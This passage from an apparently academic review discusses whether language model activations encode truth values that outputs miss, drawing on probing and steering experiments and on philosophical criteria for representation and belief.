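In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue more directly against hidden truth values. They divide false answers into two kinds. In an associated hallucination, the model relies on a strong but misleading association from training, as it might when naming Sydney the capital of Australia. In an unassociated hallucination, nothing the model has learned supports the answer.

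Activations for unassociated hallucinations formed separate clusters, and standard methods could detect these hallucinations. Activations for associated hallucinations largely overlapped with those for correct answers, so the same methods failed. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something from training, not whether what it recalls is true.

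A probe for recall would look like a probe for truth on most test sets, since most of what a model recalls about cities or elements is true. This is a concrete version of Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about common beliefs. It is less of a problem for Gekhman and colleagues, who compare answers to the same question, because knowing that a question is unfamiliar doesn't help to rank its answers. The strength of the association between an answer and the subject might help, but "BMW" is also associated with "B58", and the probe ranked "BMW" fifth of six. That is only one question, and sorting the wrong answers in *Inside-Out* by how strongly the model associates them with the subject would be a better test.

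### Errors that steering did not fix

If a model encodes the right answer, researchers might be able to make it give that answer. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpretability without actionability*, using 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent care. Qwen2.5-7B recognized 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behavior.

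The two numbers aren't comparable, because AUROC describes a ranking and the 45% also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm.

The probe could also have relied on who wrote each message. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that simply labeled every physician-written message a hazard would have an AUROC of about 0.83 without detecting any medical content.

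They tried four ways to correct the errors, one of them on a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through a layer of labeled medical concepts:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Strengthening sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
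| Changing the last token at layer 22 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Strong steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only strong steering did clearly more good than harm, and it left three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. But these failures are weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The probe used the average activation over the whole message, while the steering changed only the last token. The steering direction was also computed from the difference between hazards the model caught and those it missed. Its cosine similarity with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases was only 0.50, so most of each push was in directions unrelated to that distinction.

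### What is left, and compared with what

How much hidden knowledge remains depends on what the activations are competing against:

| Baseline | What activations add |
|---|---|
| The model's judgment of one answer at a time | K higher by 12.5–57% (Gekhman and colleagues) |
| The probability of an answer's words, without seeing the options | Up to 32 points of accuracy on science and general knowledge, 38–52 on TruthfulQA (Armstrong and colleagues) |
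| The model's confidence, for predicting loss | About 40% of the original correlation on average (Carmichael) |
| A predictor trained on outputs | 0.002–0.060 in AUROC (*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*) |
| Another model's activations | A small advantage on facts, none in mathematics (Ashuach and colleagues) |

Probes show the largest gains when compared with the weakest baselines, and comparisons with stricter baselines give little support to the claim that models encode far more facts than their outputs reveal. The evidence better supports the smaller claim that activations often contain some information about correctness that the tested output measures miss, at least for facts. The ranking result of Gekhman and colleagues is still the best evidence for a larger claim. Testing it properly would require training a classifier on the output scores with the same questions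 and labels as the probe, and also letting the model compare all the candidate answers.

Even a gap that remained after this test would not show that the encoded fact has no effect on the model's outputs. If a model never writes "Volvo Buses" but gives it a 98% chance of being true when shown it, whatever the model has learned about the bus probably affects that judgment, even if it has little influence on the answers the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues didn't change any activations, so the fact may also raise the probability of writing "Volvo Buses" from, say, one in a billion to one in a million. That would affect the output, but 1,000 samples would almost never reveal it.

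## Does an unused value count as a representation?

Suppose a model reads the novel in which London is the capital of France, then answers "Paris" when a user asks about the actual world. A probe recovers "true in the novel" for the London sentence, but reversing that value changes nothing the model computes, on this prompt or any other. More experiments would not settle whether the model represents the sentence as true in the novel, because people who agree on all the results can still disagree about what "represent" requires. On the weakest proposal, the activations only have to carry the information.

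### Is information enough?

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three senses in which neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation". In the first sense, a state represents anything it carries information about. In the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. In the third, the system must actually use the information. An unused truth value counts as a representation in the first sense but not the third. It arguably counts in the second, since researchers often treat anything a linear probe can read as usable.

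The first usage is common in machine learning, and it lets researchers compare activations without settling philosophical questions. But it is very permissive. Baker and colleagues point out that under it, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunlight.

This usage also leaves no room for misrepresentation. If a brain area that responds to faces also responds to electrical outlets, it correctly represents "face or outlet". Likewise, an activation that responds both to sentences that are true in the novel and to those that merely repeat its wording would correctly represent "true in the novel or worded like it". Scientists usually narrow down what a response represents by asking what the response is for. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa note in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that pressing on a closed eye also makes retinal neurons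 fire, but scientists say these neurons represent light because only their response to light is related to vision.

Few philosophers, if any, defend the first, permissive usage as a complete account. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites Fred Dretske for informational theories, which tie what a state represents to what it correlates with, and Jerry Fodor for causal theories, which tie it to what normally causes the state. Someone can accept either theory of *what* a state represents and still think that only some states represent anything. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), Dretske separated information from representation, which he reserved for states that play a content-bearing role in a system's processing. The same paper reports that many theoretical traditions do count statistical encodings as representations,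 so the permissive usage is still common.

### A job to do

People usually talk about representations to explain how a system works, and a state that does nothing can't explain much. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues more generally that anyone who says a state is a representation has to explain how it serves as one in the system. He calls this the job description challenge.

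To count as a representation, a state must have an effect that depends on what the state stands for. Having just any effect isn't enough. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the gun, but we learn nothing by saying that the pin represents the trigger.

An unused value has no effect, so it fails the test. The premise values that Schouten and colleagues changed do better, because their effect on a hypothesis depended on whether the premise entailed or contradicted it.

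### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this kind of demand into tests for language models. She proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task at hand.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

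Harding takes the criteria for representation from several philosophical theories and presents them as building blocks rather than a strict definition. The first criterion is that the activation carries the relevant information, which a probe shows if it works on new examples. The second is that the model uses that information. To test this, researchers reduce the information, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and check whether the model does worse at the task.

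Reducing the information requires a way to measure it. Harding's measure depends on a probe. For a property with two values, if the probe gives one of them probability p, the information in an activation is

information = p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the probe gives "true in the novel" a probability of 0.9, the measure is −0.47 bits. If an intervention lowers the probability to 0.5, the measure falls to −1 bit, its lowest possible value. The measure reflects how certain the probe is, whether or not the probe is right.

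But nobody knows how the later layers decode the value, if they do. Harding therefore requires the information to fall for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She suggests, for example, that such probes should be linear and no larger than necessary. On her account, a probe stands in for a decoder inside the model, but an idle value has no such decoder for the probe to stand in for.

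Her third criterion is meant to help explain failures. Suppose the French government returns to Paris at the end of the novel, but the model still encodes "London is the capital of France" as true in the novel and answers "London". If correcting the value also corrects the answer, the mistaken value probably caused the mistake. Millière and Buckner describe the same test for whether a model has misrepresented a subject as plural, but add that it requires a theory of what the activation is supposed to track, since having an effect doesn't by itself make a state correct or incorrect. A value that doesn't affect the output couldn't explain a wrong answer, though it might still fail to match the novel.

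*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts an information condition almost identical to Harding's, and closely related conditions on use. It rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion and objects to Harding's view that representation is relative to a task.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more, because they want to know when an internal value is like a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a value can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

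| Standard | What it requires | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The value is mostly right where we expect the model to have true beliefs | True beliefs should help explain the model's success |
| Coherence | The values roughly obey logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change them | Otherwise it is unclear what the model believes |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | Researchers can then read beliefs about questions they can't label |
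| Use | The model tends to use the value, as it would a belief, to determine its output | Beliefs guide action |

The uniformity requirement is partly about what researchers can detect. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, and they expect that better methods could reveal uniformity where current probes find none.

An unused value could meet the first three standards, so only the fourth rules it out. Their example of use also shows that a model can use a value without expressing it in its output. A user who wants to stay dry in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the encoding of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, that is evidence that it used the value, even though umbrellas don't appear in its new answer.

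For context-relative truth, accuracy matters as much as use. Herrmann and Levinstein list "true at world w" among the properties that a probe could detect while passing a coherence test. "True in the novel" is one such property, because a novel can be consistent, but it fails the accuracy standard once the test includes facts that the novel changes. If the novel makes London the capital of France, the value the model assigns to that claim isn't a belief that London is the capital of France, even if the model relies heavily on it. It could still be part of a belief that London is the capital in the novel. Harding's criteria don't exclude "true in the novel", since they allow any property that varies between inputs.

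### Believing, supposing and evaluating

Chalmers's proposal can accommodate such values more easily because it includes attitudes other than belief. He wants to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are relations to a proposition such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument. He argues that an interpreter needs to know the proposition as well as the active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The interpreter also needs to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because the system might have it as a goal or merely suppose it.

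His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain move will win. He avoids the dispute about whether AI systems have minds by using a broader notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat can represent that it is 60 degrees and aim for 70.

Chalmers would infer a model's attitudes from its activations by combining facts about its computation and environment with a theory of what gives internal states their content. No complete theory exists, but most candidates appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses that state, or both. Probes provide evidence about the information, while interventions help show how it is used. For example, researchers trained a model on moves from the board game Othello and used probes to identify which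 squares held black tiles. When they altered the activations so that a black tile registered as white, the model chose moves that suited a white tile. Chalmers thinks this intervention makes a much stronger case for an attitude than the probe alone.

For the novel, a thought log could contain either of these entries:

- Suppose: London is the capital of France.
- Believe: in the novel, London is the capital of France.

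A probe for "true in the novel" could succeed whether the value is an intermediate step or idle. Chalmers concedes that probing has no obvious way to identify attitudes that aren't like belief, so any difference would have to come from how the model uses the value. He also describes "reason logging", which would link each attitude to the later ones it helped to produce. Only an intermediate value would have a link to a later entry.

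Lewis's semantic values don't fit neatly into such a log. In one possible format for entries, which Chalmers takes from Lewis, a person believes or desires, to some degree and at some time, the proposition that a sentence expresses in a context. At time 1, "It is raining" expresses the proposition that it is raining at time 1. The entry would leave out whether the sentence is true at time 2, although "It will be raining" depends on that. A model could therefore use a semantic value without having any attitude whose content is that value. Chalmers allows for contents other than traditional propositions, so he could extend the format.

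### Use without assertion

Harding, like Herrmann and Levinstein, tests for use by looking at the model's output. Semantics suggests a less strict test. For Lewis and Dummett, the reason to assign a sentence a semantic value is that the value helps determine the values of larger sentences, whether or not anyone asserts the original sentence. By analogy, a value in a model should count as a representation if it helps determine some other value. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish effects on outward behavior from effects on other parts of the system. Their example is neurons that hold information in working memory that turns out not to be needed.

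A value can also pass this test even if it doesn't affect the output on every prompt. Suppose the model judges "London is the capital in the novel, and Lyon is the capital in the actual world" by evaluating each half and combining the results.

| First half | Second half | Whole sentence | Would reversing the first half change the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | no |
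| false | true | false | yes |
| false | false | false | no |

The Lyon claim is false, so the sentence falls in the second row, and intervening on the first half would have no effect even though the model followed the rule for "and" correctly. The same happens with "It will be raining" if it rains at times 2 and 3, because changing the value at time 3 alone does not change the sentence's value at time 1. A value is idle only if it makes no difference on any prompt. Harding's framework allows for this because her criteria apply to activations across a whole set of inputs.

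A value that nothing in the model uses fails even the generous test. Dummett had a reason to separate ½ from 0, because they behave differently under negation. If nothing in a model responds differently to "true in the novel" and "false in the novel", there is no comparable reason to attribute the distinction to the model rather than to the probe that researchers trained to draw it.

A truth value that the model doesn't use is still real information. Baker and colleagues compare information in an unusual format to an encrypted file, which might represent its contents only for someone who has the key. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature, so an unused truth value is more like the rock. Even for the thermometer, it is debatable whether it represents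 temperature in itself or only for someone who reads it.

A developer can also give an unused value a function in the combined system of model and monitor by connecting the probe to a monitor that flags certain answers. Brain-computer interfaces already work in a similar way. Baker and colleagues note that neural activity correlated with an intended movement but driving no muscle could be ideal for controlling a robotic arm. A value the model never uses might therefore be very useful for detecting false statements, even if it does little to explain why the model made them.

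### Used elsewhere, or used once

A value that seems unused in one context could be useful in another. Suppose "true in the novel" has no effect on the model's answer about the actual capital but determines its answer about which prize the narrator wins. It then seems wrong to say that the model doesn't represent the value. Harding would say that the model represents it for the question about the prize, while *Representation in large language models* would not tie the verdict to a task. The disagreement is mostly verbal as long as we specify which questions the value affects.

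This reply works only if the same encoding affects the other answer. The experiment with Spanish text showed that a model can encode the same information in more than one form. If the answer about the prize depends on a different encoding, the one that the probe reads is still unused. And if a truth value appears only in the last layer's output, in a direction that the conversion into scores ignores, the model can't use that encoding in any context.

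A second reply appeals to training. On many theories, a state's function comes from a history of selection, and Millière and Buckner count learning as such a history. A fuel gauge still has the function of measuring fuel after its wire to the dashboard comes loose. A truth value could likewise keep its function after the model stops using it.

The small transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues studied suggests how a model might come to encode a truth value that it no longer uses. It learned to encode whether one statement was true because that helped it predict the next one. Fine-tuning could stop a model from using such an encoding without removing it. To check, researchers could reverse the value in copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If this changed the model's predictions early in training but not at the end, the value would be left over from an earlier use.

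This reply also has limits. Baker and colleagues mention the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that training benefits from starting with many different structures because some of them will prove useful. A structure that never contributed anything may have been useful as a spare, but that doesn't give it the function of tracking truth. If researchers invent a novel after training ends, training can't have selected an encoding of that novel's facts specifically. At most, it selected a general ability to evaluate sentences against earlier text. Harding adds that it is unclear whether learning from a prompt should count as a selection process.

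Even if a model's training history justifies calling a leftover value a representation, the value would be evidence about how the model developed but would not explain anything the model does now.

### Theories of meaning in transformers

The case for intermediate truth values would be stronger if transformers processed language as some theory of meaning describes. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, asks whether they do. On Grindrod's account, a system implements a theory if its objects, structures and processes correspond to those in the theory. Grindrod assumes that language models interpret sentences, but thinks the comparison is worthwhile even if they are only scientific models of systems that do.

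A transformer first looks up the same list of numbers for a word in every context. This list could correspond to the word's standing meaning, and the later activations to what the word means on a particular occasion. Radical contextualists hold that the meaning of any sentence can vary from one occasion to another. Grindrod argues that transformers work in a way that resembles this view but also keep something like standing meanings, which fits better with the opposing view.

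Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the initial lists contain information about meaning. They grouped the 50,265 tokens of RoBERTa, a small model, into 200 clusters with similar lists. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly of word fragments and symbols. In 67 of the others, the words were clearly related in meaning, such as words for family members or parts of the body. This is evidence against the idea that the initial lists are mere placeholders and all meaning comes from context. But clusters, like probes, show only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it.

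Standing word meanings resemble Lewis's semantic values in that both contribute to what a sentence conveys without being what anyone asserts, but standing meanings aren't truth values. To implement Lewis's theory, a model would need a value for "It is raining" at a later time and a process corresponding to "will" that uses that value. An unused value could at most meet the first requirement.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, compares five positions on whether models understand language and defends a sixth. He argues that language models have both inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, and referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world. A model with inferential semantics can infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle. As part of his evidence for referential semantics, he points out that researchers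 can match words across languages without a dictionary, because the words' activations are arranged similarly in each language.

However, the researchers do the matching. Millière and Buckner warn that structural similarities of this kind are easy to find and give content to a state only if the system uses them. Søgaard's definition of having semantics assumes nothing about internal states, so a model could meet it without encoding truth values. Neither his position nor Grindrod's depends on truth values that differ from what a model asserts.

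### Verdicts on the novel

The positions give different verdicts on "true in the novel", depending on what the value does:

| Position | Affects an answer that doesn't express it | Unused for this question but used for another | Never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information suffices | represents | represents | represents |
| Harding | represents, if it could also be wrong | represents for the other question only | does not represent |
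| *Representation in large language models* | represents | probably represents | does not represent |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | possibly a belief about the novel, not about France | possibly a belief about the novel, not about France | not a belief |
| Chalmers | a supposition, or a belief about the novel | a supposition, or a belief about the novel | depends on which theory of content is right |

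Everyone listed in the table can accept that a value can matter without appearing in the model's answer. They disagree most about the last column, where evidence is also hardest to get because no experiment can test every prompt.

The same positions apply to a model playing a role. If Gemma kept encoding the facts about chakras while it preached about chakras, but used those encodings only after the role ended, its case would belong in the middle column. If it stopped computing the encodings, no activation would represent the facts. Chalmers could still credit the model with a dispositional belief, which he locates in the weights, just as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France.
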